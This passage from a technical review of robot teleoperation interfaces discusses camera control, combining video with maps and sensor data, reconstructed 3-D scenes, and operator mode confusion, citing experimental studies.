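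In an experiment on this trade-off, 65 people drove a simulated four-wheeled rescue robot through a warehouse and through a rugged outdoor landscape about four times as large. Each environment contained 12 red cubes with a yellow letter on one side, and participants had 15 minutes to find cubes and read the letters. Some had a fixed camera, some had one movable camera, and some had both on separate screens. Those with a movable camera found more cubes in both environments, whether or not they also had the fixed one. The evidence is moderate, because three of the four comparisons that favoured movable cameras reach the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a movable camera cannot be worse.

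The recordings of camera movement are more informative. Participants with one movable camera had it more than 10 degrees off-centre for about 6 minutes and 20 seconds of the 15 minutes. They brought it back to within 10 degrees an average of 87 times, or roughly once every ten seconds. Some of these returns may have been sweeps past the centre, but using a single camera for both searching and driving still appears to take a lot of work. Forgetting to re-centre the camera even once could lead an operator to drive into a wall.

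Participants who also had a fixed camera for driving left the movable one off-centre for about ten and a half minutes and re-centred it 62 times. Hughes and Lewis think they looked at the fixed camera's picture when they wanted to drive. A permanent forward view removes the need to re-centre, which is a strong argument for providing one. But it requires a second video stream, and Nielsen and colleagues note that systems with several cameras need fast connections to avoid delay. Participants with two cameras also found no more cubes than those with one movable camera, so searchers gain little from the extra screen. Any benefit would come from preventing collisions and wrong turnings, which Hughes and Lewis did not count.

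A cheaper option is for the software to re-centre the camera automatically when the operator starts to drive, or after the robot has gone a metre or two. Hughes and Lewis proposed automating the realignment based on their results, but did not test it. Such a rule would have prevented the 2002 accident. However, it would also turn the camera away from a wall that the operator is watching while driving slowly alongside it, and looking sideways like this is a good reason to have a movable camera. An operator who does not notice the camera turning will also make the opposite mistake, believing that an object straight ahead is off to the left. A button that re-centres the camera avoids both problems, but the operator has to remember to press it.

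### Showing the camera's direction

If the camera stays where the operator leaves it, the interface has to show where it points. Hughes and Lewis gave some of their participants a compass with two hands, a short one for the robot and a long one for the camera. The compass made no significant difference to the number of cubes they found. Among participants with two screens, those with the compass panned the camera less, and the researchers suggest that the others were moving it to find out where it pointed. Team A at RoboCup had an indicator of the camera's position relative to the robot's body, but Scholtz and colleagues could not tell from the competition how useful it was.

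A separate indicator is easy to add, but there is little evidence that it prevents accidents, and the operator has to look at it. The operator in 2002 was sure where the camera pointed and would have had no reason to check a small dial in the corner of the screen. Keeping part of the robot in the picture works better in this respect because the operator sees it without looking for it. Front wheels at the bottom of the screen show that the camera faces forward, and a side panel shows that it doesn't. Hughes and Lewis were unsure whether such cues convey how far the camera has turned, and the cues disappear when the operator tilts the camera up or zooms in.

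An integrated 3-D display makes the camera's direction even harder to overlook. In the version Nielsen and colleagues built, the operator sees a model of the robot from above and behind, with the map drawn as a floor with low walls. The live video appears on a flat panel in this scene. When the camera turns left, the panel moves to the left of the robot model. The operator therefore sees which way the camera is pointing while watching the video.

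Nielsen and colleagues tested this with a pan-tilt camera, which can turn sideways and up and down. Visitors to the St. Louis Science Center drove a simulated robot through a maze and looked for flags at the ends of side corridors. They used either the integrated display or separate video and map windows, with either a fixed or a movable camera. 44 people tried each combination.

| Camera | Display | Mean collisions | Mean time |
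|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Separate windows | 11.1 | 249 s |
| Fixed | Integrated 3-D | 4.11 | 181 s |
| Movable | Separate windows | 6.04 | 250 s |
| Movable | Integrated 3-D | 0.56 | 157 s |

People with separate windows and a movable camera typically stopped at each junction, turned the camera to look down the side corridor, re-centred it and drove on. They drove less far than people with a fixed camera, who had to drive a little way into each corridor to look, but their slower speed cancelled out the time this saved. With the integrated display, people slowed down at junctions but generally kept moving, and often didn't re-centre the camera before continuing. They could leave it off-centre because the display showed both the camera's direction and the walls in front of the robot.

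Much of the integrated display's benefit must come from placing the robot and the walls in one picture, rather than from the moving video panel. The display also prevented many collisions when the camera was fixed and its direction was never in question, about 7 per person compared with 5.5 when the camera could move. Other experiments by the same team looked at this more closely. The simulator supplied a perfect map of a flat maze. On a real site with a poor map, a driver who leaves the camera off-centre and relies on the drawn walls could hit something missing from the map, so stopping to re-centre the camera would be safer.

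### Reversing and changing views

A rear camera fills the largest gap in what the operator can see, and Team A's operator used one to back out of places too tight to turn round in. He had to select it by hand, even when the robot was already reversing. Scholtz and colleagues recommended that the interface switch to the rear view automatically when the robot reverses.

An interface that shows the rear view also needs controls that match it. In the rear picture, driving forward makes everything recede, and the robot's left is on the right of the screen. Keyes and colleagues tested a robot with front and rear cameras in 2006. One version of the interface reversed the forward and backward commands whenever the operator chose the rear camera, so that pushing the stick forward always moved the robot toward what the camera showed. People using this version had fewer collisions. Without the reversal,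 people with both cameras did about as well as people with only the front camera.

Praveena, Molina and colleagues, in *Understanding Control Frames in Multi-Camera Robot Telemanipulation*, extended this idea to cameras that face in quite different directions. In their experiment, 24 people used a hand-held controller to move a simulated robot arm through kitchen tasks while watching three fixed cameras. In one condition, the controls always matched the camera above the robot's base. In the other two, they matched the view the participant had selected, either by pressing a button or by looking at it, as measured by an eye tracker. Participants scored significantly higher on the tasks in both of these conditions than with the fixed controls.

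Switching slowed people down because the same movement of the robot arm required a different hand movement after each switch, and they had to adjust. Compared with fixed controls, the five most successful participants took 32 per cent longer on the subtasks they completed when they switched with the button, and 43 per cent longer when they switched by gaze. But all five finished every task in at least one of the switching conditions, while only one of them did so with fixed controls.

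Four participants often forgot to press the button when they were absorbed in the task, and collided with things or dropped them as a result. Like the operator in 2002, they acted on a setting that had been right for the previous job. Marking the active view with a green border did not stop people from forgetting. Eye tracking removed the need for the button, but the least successful participants tended to glance at another view just for information and found that their controls had changed, because the interface can't distinguish a glance from a decision to switch. Praveena and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that the operator looks at a view to indicate it and presses a button to confirm.

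### Turning the camera with the head

With a head-worn display, the operator can aim the camera by turning their head. The camera turns the same way, so the operator can feel where it points without reading an indicator. Facing forward again re-centres it.

Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence*, compared controlling a camera with the head and with a joystick. Their 17 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and guided a four-legged robot through a real maze, photographing symbols on its foam walls. They could switch between a fixed camera on the robot's body and a movable one above it. When participants drove with joysticks, controlling the movable camera with the head cut the average time from 258 to 178 seconds and the average number of wall contacts from 6.05 to 2.79. They also switched cameras 1.6 times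 per run instead of 6.4, because they spent most of the run looking through the movable one. Participants found nearly all the symbols with either method.

Part of this difference comes from the joystick version's design, in which participants used the same controllers for driving and for the camera and had to press a button to switch between them. Participants also drove the robot by walking on a treadmill, which left a joystick free for the camera. Head control was still faster there, at 214 seconds compared with 282, but the number of wall contacts was almost the same, at 4.96 and 5.13. Head control therefore saves time even when driving and the camera have separate controls, but the reduction in wall contacts may depend on sharing them. A joystick interface with separate sticks for the robot and camera would be a fairer comparison.

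A camera controlled by head movements can still point off-centre. The robot's camera has a limited turning range and may lag behind a quick head movement, so for a moment the operator looks one way while the camera points another. The system measures the head's direction from a starting reference, so an operator who has gradually shifted their feet can feel that they are facing straight ahead while the camera points to one side. The participants could reset this reference, but again they had to know that it was necessary.

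*SPOT* (Fang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the operator look around without moving the robot's cameras. The system records demonstrations for training humanoid robots. Two fisheye cameras on the robot, one for each of the operator's eyes, capture almost everything in front of it, and software projects the images onto a virtual hemisphere around the operator. The operator looks around within this picture, and head movements don't control the robot. The software also cancels the cameras' rotation, so the scene stays still when the robot turns or stumbles.

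Ten operators used this display and two alternatives: a first-person view 110 degrees wide and 70 degrees high, which moved with the head, and a view of the robot from outside. To find and pick up an object that appeared off to the side, they needed 7.4 seconds with the wide display, 11.2 with the narrower view and 9.2 with the outside view. The outside view was best for spotting the object, because operators could see it immediately. In a second task, the robot started with its back to a light switch and had to turn round, walk over and press it. This took 11.5, 18.2 and 16.9 seconds respectively, but Fang and colleagues averaged only the successful attempts, and just 8 per cent of attempts with the outside view succeeded. Operators lost track of which way the robot was facing once it had turned.

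The team then removed one feature at a time. In the light-switch task, the time rose from 11.5 seconds to 14.6 without a separate picture for each eye, 17.1 without the wide view, and 18.4 without stabilization. In a task where the robot had to pick up an object on each side, stabilization made little difference, but the wide view and the separate pictures each saved about four seconds. The keyhole effect and misjudged depth therefore slowed these operators about equally when they worked with both hands, and an unsteady frame of reference slowed them most when the robot had to turn.

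Stabilization also lets the picture point in a different direction from the robot's body, the condition that caused the accident in 2002. Fang and colleagues' operators could often see the robot's arms, which show where it is facing. When no part of a wheeled robot's body is in view, designers who stabilize the picture should draw the robot's front into it.

Headsets are also tiring. Operators rated comfort at 4.0 out of 5 for the stabilized display, 1.4 for the narrower first-person view, and 4.8 for the outside view, which did not require an immersive display. Someone who supervises robots for a whole shift and seldom drives would probably do better with an ordinary screen.

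### Letting software aim the camera

A person supervising an autonomous robot doesn't need to steer it, but still has to look in the right place. In *Active Telepresence Assistance for Supervisory Control*, Valiton, Baez and colleagues asked 14 people to watch a nursing robot sort and stack cups, and to approve or reject each action before the robot carried it out. The robot had a fixed wide-angle camera on its head and a movable one on the hand it wasn't using. The researchers introduced 11 to 15 errors into each trial, such as a gripper misaligned with a cup or a cup picked up in the wrong order.

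When software aimed the hand camera, participants decided faster than when they aimed it themselves, but they were no more accurate. The software was designed to keep the working hand in the middle of the picture, view it from the side and keep the picture upright relative to gravity. When the software also chose which of the two cameras to show, participants became less confident in their judgements and trusted the automatic camera control less. Participants preferred different cameras for the same kind of error, and some switched back and forth several times before deciding.

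Software that aims a camera saves the supervisor a tedious job and still lets them choose which camera to watch. If the software selects the camera, a supervisor who suspects an error just outside the picture can't check. Valiton and colleagues suggest letting people override the selection. The supervisor would also need to see which camera is active and where it points, because they won't remember choosing a view that changed automatically.

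## Combining video, maps and sensor readings

A robot's camera can fail to show an obstacle directly ahead. In one test of a rescue robot, a search-and-rescue expert was driving in safe mode when the robot stopped at a panel of Plexiglas, a clear plastic. The video showed an open path, while a map built from sonar readings showed the obstacle on another screen. The expert switched to teleoperation mode, in which the robot no longer stops itself before an obstacle, and drove it through the panel.

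Sonar times the echo of a sound pulse, and clear plastic returns an echo much as brick does. The system had therefore detected the panel and displayed it on the sonar map, so another sensor would not have helped. The error began at Level 1 if the expert never looked at the map, or at Level 2 if the expert saw the mark but did not connect it with the stop. Either way, the expert wrongly expected the robot to roll into free space.

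### Why the mark on the map was not enough

A map and a video picture use different frames of reference, so an operator who sees them in separate windows has to convert between them. Suppose the map has north at the top. The robot faces 120 degrees, measured clockwise from north, its camera points 40 degrees to the left, and a crate appears 15 degrees to the right of the middle of the picture. The crate then lies at 120 − 40 + 15 = 95 degrees, almost due east of the robot. An operator who forgets the camera angle will look for it on the map at 135 degrees. If the crate is four metres away, the operator will be looking 2.7 metres from its mark and may match it with a different one.

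Nielsen and colleagues counted at least four frames of reference in a typical display with separate windows. The video shows the view from the camera, one dial shows the camera's tilt as seen from the robot's right side, another shows its pan as seen from above, and the map has north at the top. Operators have to convert between these frames while driving, which takes effort, and they have little reason to do it when the video shows a clear path.

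Video also tends to hold people's attention. *Comparing the Usefulness of Video and Map Information in Navigation Tasks* (Nielsen and Goodrich, 2006) cites research on television, which draws the eye because the picture keeps changing. In one of the paper's experiments, people who drove a real robot said afterwards that they had looked mostly at the video. Nielsen and Goodrich did not track eye movements, so this relies on the drivers' memory. But it fits the Plexiglas case, where the useful information was a motionless mark on the other screen.

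An operator who does look at the mark may not believe it. Suppose that four out of five obstacle marks are correct and that the camera shows 95 per cent of real obstacles. Out of 100 marks, 80 belong to real obstacles, and 76 of those are visible in the video. The picture looks empty at the other 24 marks, of which 20 are false and 4 are real. An operator who ignores those 24 marks will be right five times out of six, but will miss obstacles such as clear plastic or a dark object in a dark room, which the operator most needs sonar to find.

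False marks have several causes. A sonar beam 30 degrees wide covers about a metre at a distance of two metres, so software that draws each echo in the middle of the beam can put a post half a metre from where it stands. A map also keeps marks for objects that someone has since moved. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifts, every mark shifts relative to the robot. Operators see the robot drive through an obstacle on the screen, but they cannot see which of these errors caused it.

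### A map-centred and a video-centred display

*LASSOing HRI* (Drury and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which eight people with search-and-rescue experience reacted to such errors. The participants, aged 25 to 60, each drove two robots through a test arena. They had 25 minutes to look for victims, then five minutes for a task they hadn't been told about, which was to drive back to a place they had seen earlier. They thought aloud during the search, and the researchers scored their remarks as signs of good or poor awareness.

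One robot had an integrated 3-D display centred on the map, with blue blocks in the middle of the screen forming the map around a red model of the robot. The other robot had a video-centred display, with a large picture from the front or rear camera and a smaller one from the other camera, mirrored like a car's rear-view mirror. The map was at the edge of the screen, and the operator could replace it with a close-up of the laser readings. Below the main picture, a ring of boxes showed how close obstacles were on each side. A box turned yellow when an obstacle was a foot away and red at less than half a foot. When the camera turned, the ring rotated so that a red box stayed lined up with the obstacle in the picture.

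The table gives the percentage of remarks with each display that showed good or poor awareness of each kind. There were 100 remarks with the map-centred display and 92 with the video-centred one. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the displays were equally good.

| Awareness of | Map-centred: good / poor | Video-centred: good / poor | p |
|---|---|---|---|
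| Location | 15 / 18 | 14.1 / 14.1 | .7 |
| Activities | 6 / 3 | 15.2 / 1.1 | .02 |
| Surroundings | 12 / 21 | 29.3 / 23.9 | .13 |
| Status | 2 / 6 | 1.1 / 9.8 | .28 |
| Overall mission | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3.2 | .91 |

Drury and colleagues conclude that the map-centred display is better for awareness of location and status, and the video-centred display for awareness of surroundings and activities. Only the difference for activities is significant. For status, people made two remarks showing good awareness and six showing poor awareness with the map-centred display, compared with one and nine with the video-centred display. For location, they made slightly more remarks showing good awareness with the map-centred display, but also more showing poor awareness. The study therefore gives hardly any support to the map's claimed advantages.

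The result for activities is also less certain than it looks, because five independent comparisons between equally good displays have about a one in ten chance of producing at least one p-value of .02 or lower. The explanation is plausible, though. People could tell from the video whether the robot was moving because the scene slid past or stayed still, whereas a small movement of a model on a map is easy to miss. The coloured boxes also helped. One participant could tell from them where the robot could still go in a tight space, and said, "Got red all around me except forward and backwards".

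Participants with the map-centred display noticed the blue blocks but did not always trust them, because they had seen the robot go "through" them. The blocks also covered part of the video. When the camera turned, the video panel slanted so much that people tilted their heads to look at it. Other problems were unrelated to maps. The robot lacked the lights and rear camera that the other robot had, and one participant could barely make out the picture. The experiment compared two complete systems, so it cannot show how much of the difference was due to the choice between map and video.

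### Drawing the map and the video in one scene

Besides their experiment with a movable camera, Nielsen and colleagues compared their own integrated 3-D display with separate windows in several other tasks.

In the path-following experiment, operators drove a robot along a set route. Thirty-two people did this in simulation, and another eight drove a real robot, more than 700 metres away, through a laboratory full of cardboard boxes. Everyone used both displays. In the map-building experiment, 60 visitors to a science centre explored a simulated room full of walls and obstacles, half with each display. In the search experiment, 18 people had six minutes to explore a simulated cave and identify who was in its cells. They also searched a real building for hidden objects.

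| Task | Separate windows | Integrated 3-D display |
|---|---|---|
| Path following, simulated | 249 s, 237 collisions in all | 212 s, 30 collisions in all |
| Path following, real robot | 553 s, 83 collisions in all | 270 s, 6 collisions in all |
| Map building, simulated | 272 s, 14.9 collisions each | 178 s, 5.1 collisions each |
| Cave search, simulated | 18.1 places identified, 8.6 collisions each | 21.1 places identified, 4.8 collisions each |

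The map-building figures probably understate the difference because they include only people who finished. Of the 30 people with separate windows, 17 got the robot stuck against a wall and could not free it, compared with 9 of the 30 with the integrated display. The average for separate windows is therefore more likely to leave out the slower and clumsier drivers. Those who finished with the integrated display did not avoid collisions simply by luck, since they also stayed further from obstacles, at 0.85 metres on average instead of 0.74.

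The advantage was much smaller in the search of the real building. People found about as many objects with either display and took about as long overall, but they spent 40.0 seconds identifying each object with the integrated display and 44.5 with separate windows. This makes sense because the integrated display mainly helps people see where the robot can go. Once the robot reaches an object hidden in a pile of Styrofoam, the operator needs a good picture and a camera that is easy to aim.

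Nielsen and colleagues offer three reasons for the better driving. First, the map, robot and video share a frame of reference, so the operator does not have to convert between them. Second, the robot moves on the screen as the operator expects, because pushing the joystick forward always moves the robot model into the scene. On a map with north at the top, a robot facing south moves down the screen instead. Third, the viewpoint can change with the task, from close behind the robot for driving to higher up for planning a route.

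The third reason is also a weakness of the experiments. In several of the tasks, the researchers chose a suitable viewpoint for the integrated display but left the separate windows as they were. In the path-following experiment, the integrated display also moved the virtual robot to make up for the communication delay, which could account for part of its lead. The researchers had designed both displays themselves. Drury and colleagues, who tested a display of the same type against a well-developed rival, found that neither was clearly better. The studies support using a common frame of reference, but they do not show that an integrated display is always better than a good video display.

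All these environments were also flat. The robot's laser scanned a single plane a few inches above the floor, and the software gave everything the laser detected a height the designers had chosen. A brick and a wall could therefore look equally tall. The laser would detect only the legs of a table, so an operator might drive a robot with a high mast into the table top while the screen showed clear floor. A hole would also look like floor, because it reflects nothing at the height of the scan.

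### When video helps and when it doesn't

Nielsen and Goodrich tested whether operators do better with both a map and video than with either alone. In simulation, 24 people drove through mazes with 42 turns each, using the map only, the video only or both. The researchers then built a 50-metre obstacle course in the corridors of a university building and analysed the runs of 18 people who drove a real robot along it. The real robot protected itself from collisions, so they counted how often it had to do so.

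| Display | Simulated maze: time, collisions | Real corridor: time, self-protective actions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate windows, map only | 258 s, 9.8 | 319 s, 46.9 |
| Separate windows, map and video | 271 s, 8.5 | 247 s, 36.3 |
| Separate windows, video only | 366 s, 19.1 | 243 s, 38.8 |
| Integrated 3-D, map only | 196 s, 1.3 | 227 s, 28.6 |
| Integrated 3-D, map and video | 208 s, 1.3 | 205 s, 24.8 |
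| Integrated 3-D, video only | 351 s, 22.7 | Not tested |

In the maze, people with separate windows did best with the map and much worse with video alone. In the corridor, the separate map alone was the slowest display. Nielsen and Goodrich attribute the reversal to what the camera could see. The maze kept doubling back, and a wall often filled the whole picture, with no edge to show where the passage continued. The corridor had only one right-angled turn, and most obstacles were lower than the camera, with their edges nearly always visible, so drivers could see much of the route ahead. These drivers also complained that the map was too small and that they had trouble relating the joystick to the robot symbol when it wasn't pointing up the screen.

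Map quality may have mattered too, because the simulator supplied exact positions while the real robot built its map from its own sensor readings. The experiments also differed in the robot's ability to protect itself, so the visible edges are the most likely explanation but not the only one.

When people used separate windows in the maze, adding video to the map increased the average time from 258 to 271 seconds, not a significant difference. Nielsen and Goodrich nevertheless suggest that video slowed people down, after allowing for practice. Among people who had already driven with one of these two displays, those using the map alone averaged 238 seconds and those using the map with video averaged 273. With only 12 people using each display and a p-value of .09, this is weak evidence that video distracts drivers from the more useful map.

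People who saw the video and map in separate windows gained little from having both. In the maze they did about as well as with the map alone, and in the corridor about as well as with the video alone. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separate windows compete for attention, while sources in an integrated display complement each other. The corridor results fit this, since adding video to the integrated map cut the time from 227 to 205 seconds, a difference that just reaches significance. In the maze, where the video was of little use, adding it to the integrated map made no significant difference.

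Whoever decides which source gets more screen space should therefore start with recordings from the kind of site where the robot will work. If the recordings show the edges of obstacles and the route beyond them, operators can drive largely by video. If they mostly show blank walls, smoke or darkness, the map should get more space. Searchers need clear video in either case, because a laser map cannot show whether a shape under a blanket is a person.

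### Reconstructed scenes

More recent displays draw the surroundings in much more detail than a floor with low walls. Some show a point cloud, a set of coloured dots each at a position measured by a depth camera, which the operator can view from any side. *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation* (Dincer, Zaremski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merged the readings of three cameras into a cloud of about 75,000 points, updated ten times a second. Thirty-one people wearing virtual-reality headsets used it to put cups into one another, stack blocks and place a wire loop over a stand. They moved one robot arm by hand, and a second arm copied the movement.

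The participants also used three other displays: the same point cloud with live video from the robot's wrist beside the gripper, four separate video screens, and a view from two cameras above the robot, one for each eye. They were fastest and most successful with the point cloud and wrist video, and they were slowest and failed most often with the four video screens. The point cloud showed how far apart things were, but its edges looked fuzzy, and the wrist video supplied the detail people needed for gripping.

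However, unlike the two video displays, the point-cloud displays also placed the remote scene around the arm that participants were holding, so the virtual gripper moved where their hand moved. Dincer and colleagues consider this match between hand and picture an important reason for the result. This match is another case of a common frame of reference, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the 3-D scene.

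Separate camera views sometimes help, though. Pairs of operators in the simulated nuclear plant did better with extra views, which showed rooms and a partner's robot that they could not otherwise see. Dincer and colleagues' participants could see their workspace in every condition but needed to judge depth, which people have to work out by comparing one view with another. *Still Not Solved*, a 2022 review of teleoperation interfaces, notes that extra sensors do not always improve awareness.

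The choice may also depend on comfort. *Vision in Action*, a robot-learning study from 2025, had eight people handle cups remotely while viewing the scene as either a point cloud or stereo video. They were slightly slower with the point cloud but felt much less motion sickness, and six preferred it.

Gaussian splatting goes further and builds a scene from many soft-edged coloured blobs that together look almost like a photograph. *From Fields to Splats* (2025), a survey of such methods, reports that people performed better with these scenes than with point clouds. *Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation* describes a system that builds such a scene while a drone explores. Five people who had never flown a quadcopter explored an arena for a minute, then had to drop a marker on one of three identical targets. They could identify the right one only by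 its surroundings, such as a red chair. The paper reports faster decisions and more accurate drops than with plain video or older kinds of map. But the participants apparently used the new display last, so some of the improvement may have come from practising the task with the other displays.

### When the reconstruction is wrong

According to *Still Not Solved*, displays that combine and interpret sensor data do part of the operator's situation-awareness work. This saves effort, but the software can introduce a comprehension error before the operator sees anything, and the error is hard to notice in a realistic scene.

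The drone system is designed on the assumption that a place does not change once the software has mapped it. If someone closes a door behind the drone, the operator still sees a photograph-like image of an open doorway. Participants who saw a robot pass through crude blue blocks had a reason to doubt the blocks, but an old image that looks like live video gives the operator no such reason and may be more convincing than a coarse map with the same error. The paper also suggests that operators can keep working with the current map when communication is slow, which is when the map is most likely to be out of date. The researchers measured image quality only from viewpoints the camera had visited, although an operator can also view the scene from elsewhere.

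Empty space in a reconstruction can also mislead operators. To reduce the number of points, Dincer and colleagues' software removed the robot and most of the table, everything outside a box around the work area, and isolated points that looked like noise. These filters were reasonable for tasks on a table, but on a building site they could delete a thin cable or a person standing just outside the box. An operator who sees a gap cannot tell whether the space is empty, whether it was hidden from every camera, or whether the software removed what was there.

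Small position errors matter most when a robot touches things. *CoEnv* (2026) describes robots that plan their movements in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the workspace. Errors of two or three millimetres per arm left a gap when two arms tried to pick up a ball together, and a cube placed slightly off-centre slid off the one beneath it. Software planned these movements, so the failures do not show what a person would have done. A person relying on the same virtual copy would see the gripper meet the ball, and would need the live video or a touch sensor to notice the gap.

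Touch readings can change how people fail. In *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me*, Shim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to lift and carry a paper cup with two robot hands. In a third of the trials, arrows at the robot's fingertips showed the force of its grip. People succeeded in 7 of 45 trials without force readings and 16 of 45 with the arrows. With the arrows, they crushed 6 cups instead of 20 but dropped 23 instead of 18, probably because they gripped too gently. They could see how hard the robot was squeezing, but they still had to learn how much force a paper cup needs. A symbol showing the safe range would have given them this Level 2 information directly.

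Researchers still know little about how people cope with faulty reconstructions. Shim and colleagues leave to later work the question of how errors in reconstruction, alignment and timing affect users. Until that is studied, an operator needs easy access to some unprocessed video to compare with the reconstruction.

### Choosing what to show

A designer can start with the list of things the operator needs to know and note which source can supply each one. Noting what each source can miss is also useful, because two sources that miss the same thing cannot be used to check each other.

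| Source | What the operator can learn from it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live video | What an object is, whether the robot is moving | Clear or dark objects, anything outside the picture |
| Sonar | Whether something is close, even if it is transparent | Exact size and direction, soft or slanting surfaces |
| Laser scan | Width of a gap and distance to a wall | Clear panels, holes, anything above or below the beam |
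| Stored map | Where the robot is and where it has been | Anything that has changed since the robot passed |
| Scene from depth cameras | Room between the robot and nearby objects | Hidden surfaces, thin or shiny objects |
| Camera on site | How the robot stands in its surroundings | Whatever the robot or a wall hides |

As the table shows, video is not a useful check on a laser scan of the Plexiglas panel, because both sensors rely on light, which passes through the plastic. Sonar or a bumper would be a useful check because neither relies on light.

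The next step is to align the sources by placing a box at a measured position near the robot, turning the camera to several angles and comparing the box in the video with its outline on the map. An error of 3 degrees in the camera's recorded direction shifts an object four metres away by 21 centimetres, which is more than the spare room in many of the gaps a rescue robot must pass through. The test should include a moving robot. If the robot turns at 45 degrees per second and the video is 0.3 seconds older than the map, the two disagree by 13.5 degrees, or nearly half a metre at a distance of two metres. The software can correct this by drawing each picture at the position and angle the robot had when the camera took it. Zoom is harder to handle. Nielsen and colleagues point out that enlarging the video panel when the camera zooms in makes the field of view seem wider, although it has become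 narrower.

A combined display has to show how old and how certain its contents are. A person who was beside the robot five seconds ago may have walked seven metres, so a mark for a person should fade or disappear within seconds. A wall does not move, but its mark can be wrong if the robot's position estimate has drifted. If the estimate drifts by 2 per cent of the distance travelled, it will be a metre off after 50 metres. An outline that widens as the estimate gets worse shows this uncertainty better than a sharp line. A sonar reading is more accurately drawn as an arc as wide as the beam than as a block, and the robot then does not appear to drive through a solid object when it passes one end of the arc.

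*TransGHOST* (2026) describes a display for eye surgery that shows the tissue hidden behind an instrument by copying it from a recent camera frame. The software records which pixels it has copied, and it leaves an area missing when it has no suitable frame. A robot display could similarly use three different appearances for surfaces the camera sees now, surfaces it saw earlier and places it has never seen. Floor that the robot has measured as empty would then look different from floor it has never measured.

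Finally, the designer has to decide when to hide a layer. *Still Not Solved* describes a tablet interface that puts different sensor displays behind tabs. This puts less information on the screen at once, but the operator has to switch tabs to see the rest, and a sonar warning behind a closed tab would be as easy to miss as the one in the Plexiglas case. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes a display that drops some elements when the vehicle resumes driving itself, and compares it with a fixed one. A changing display is less crowded, but an operator who has to step in suddenly may first have to find the missing elements.

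Hiding part of a layer can be better than hiding all of it. In Shim and colleagues' second task, people had to put the robot's fingers into openings on the far side of a box. The virtual box was solid at first and became transparent only around a nearby fingertip, while a faint outline still showed its full shape. Combined with the force arrows, this gave the highest success rate of the displays tested, 82.1 per cent. Map blocks that cover the video could fade in the same way around the spot the operator is inspecting.

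A warning that explains why the robot has stopped should stay visible whatever the operator has hidden. The interface can draw it in the video where the sensor detected the obstacle, and name the sensor. The expert in front of the Plexiglas would then have seen a sonar mark across an apparently open path when the robot stopped. The expert might still have taken it for a false echo, but could have checked by moving the robot slightly sideways. The mark for a real panel would have stayed in place on the map, while many false echoes shift or vanish when the robot moves.

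## Showing the robot's mode, condition and intentions

An operator who can see everything around the robot may still not know why it has stopped. One rescue expert in the experiment by Drury and colleagues tried to drive the robot through an opening and said, "C'mon, I know I can fit through that hole." The robot was in safe mode, which kept it from going through. The expert may well have been right that the robot would fit, but was wrong about what it would do.

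### Why has the robot stopped?

Another operator in the same experiment could not turn the robot right because of an obstacle. The operator knew that safe mode prevents collisions but had not noticed the obstacle, and said, "I don't see where I'm in contact with anything."

Drury and colleagues' scoring rules distinguish between awareness of the robot's activities, surroundings and status. Operators who notice that the robot isn't moving have good awareness of its activities. If they don't know that something is in the way, they have poor awareness of its surroundings. If they know about the obstacle but not that the robot's mode is keeping it from moving, they have poor awareness of its status. One remark can count in several categories. The researchers' example is "I know the robot isn't hitting anything, but I'm unable to move", which always counts as poor awareness of status. They found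 that operators who made remarks like this usually did not realise that safe mode was on.

Each gap in awareness tends to cause a different mistake.

| What the operator does not know | Likely mistake | What the interface should show |
|---|---|---|
| That the robot has stopped | Misjudging how far it has gone | Measured speed beside commanded speed |
| What is in the way | Taking the stop for a false alarm and turning off the protection | The obstacle, marked in the video and on the map |
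| Which rule stopped the robot | Pushing the stick harder, or looking for a fault | The active mode and the clearance it keeps |

The expert who drove through the Plexiglas panel made the second mistake. One of the two displays in Drury and colleagues' experiment had red triangles meant to prevent it, which pointed towards whatever was blocking the robot. But a triangle alone doesn't show whether the robot is touching the obstacle or safe mode has stopped it a short distance away. The operator has to back off if the robot is touching the obstacle, but if safe mode has stopped it, the operator can check the gap and perhaps continue in teleoperation mode.

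A robot also stops when a motor stalls, when someone presses the emergency stop or when the radio link fails, and the video looks much the same each time. It also looks the same when the picture has frozen but the robot is still moving. This is the most dangerous case because the operator believes the robot is standing still. A clock in the picture that advances only when new video frames arrive would let the operator see that the video has frozen.

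### How mode confusion arises

Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which autonomy mode or control setting is active. Much of the early research concerned airliners, whose flight computers gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. In a simulator study from the early 1990s, 20 airline pilots had to abort a take-off. Thirteen did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Some of them could describe the settings correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge during the aborted take-off. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, one of them simply by following standard procedure.

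Mode confusion is more likely when a system has many modes, since the operator has to remember how each one behaves. It is also more likely when the system can change mode without a command. An autopilot, for example, can change mode when it reaches a target altitude or when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. A robot might similarly drop from shared mode to safe mode when its position estimate gets worse.

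The third condition is weak feedback. In one airliner, pilots entered both the rate and the angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost alike. The last condition is a control with several effects, such as a joystick that turns the robot in one mode and only gives it a suggested direction in another.

These conditions were all present in an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. At any other moment this would only have changed the target, but this time it also started a descent with the engines at idle. The crew did not discover this until ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

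*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and having difficulty predicting its behavior. These three causes correspond closely to the three levels of situation awareness. A label that reads "SAFE" helps only with the first, because an operator can read it and still not know that the robot won't go through a 70-cm gap.

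The simplest remedy is to have fewer modes, although designers often add modes because different jobs need them. The usual alternative is a permanent sign, but operators easily stop noticing it, as happened with the people who forgot to switch camera views despite a green border. A sound or vibration when the mode changes is harder to miss, particularly if the operator didn't command the change. The display should then show what changed and why, long enough for an operator who was looking elsewhere to catch up.

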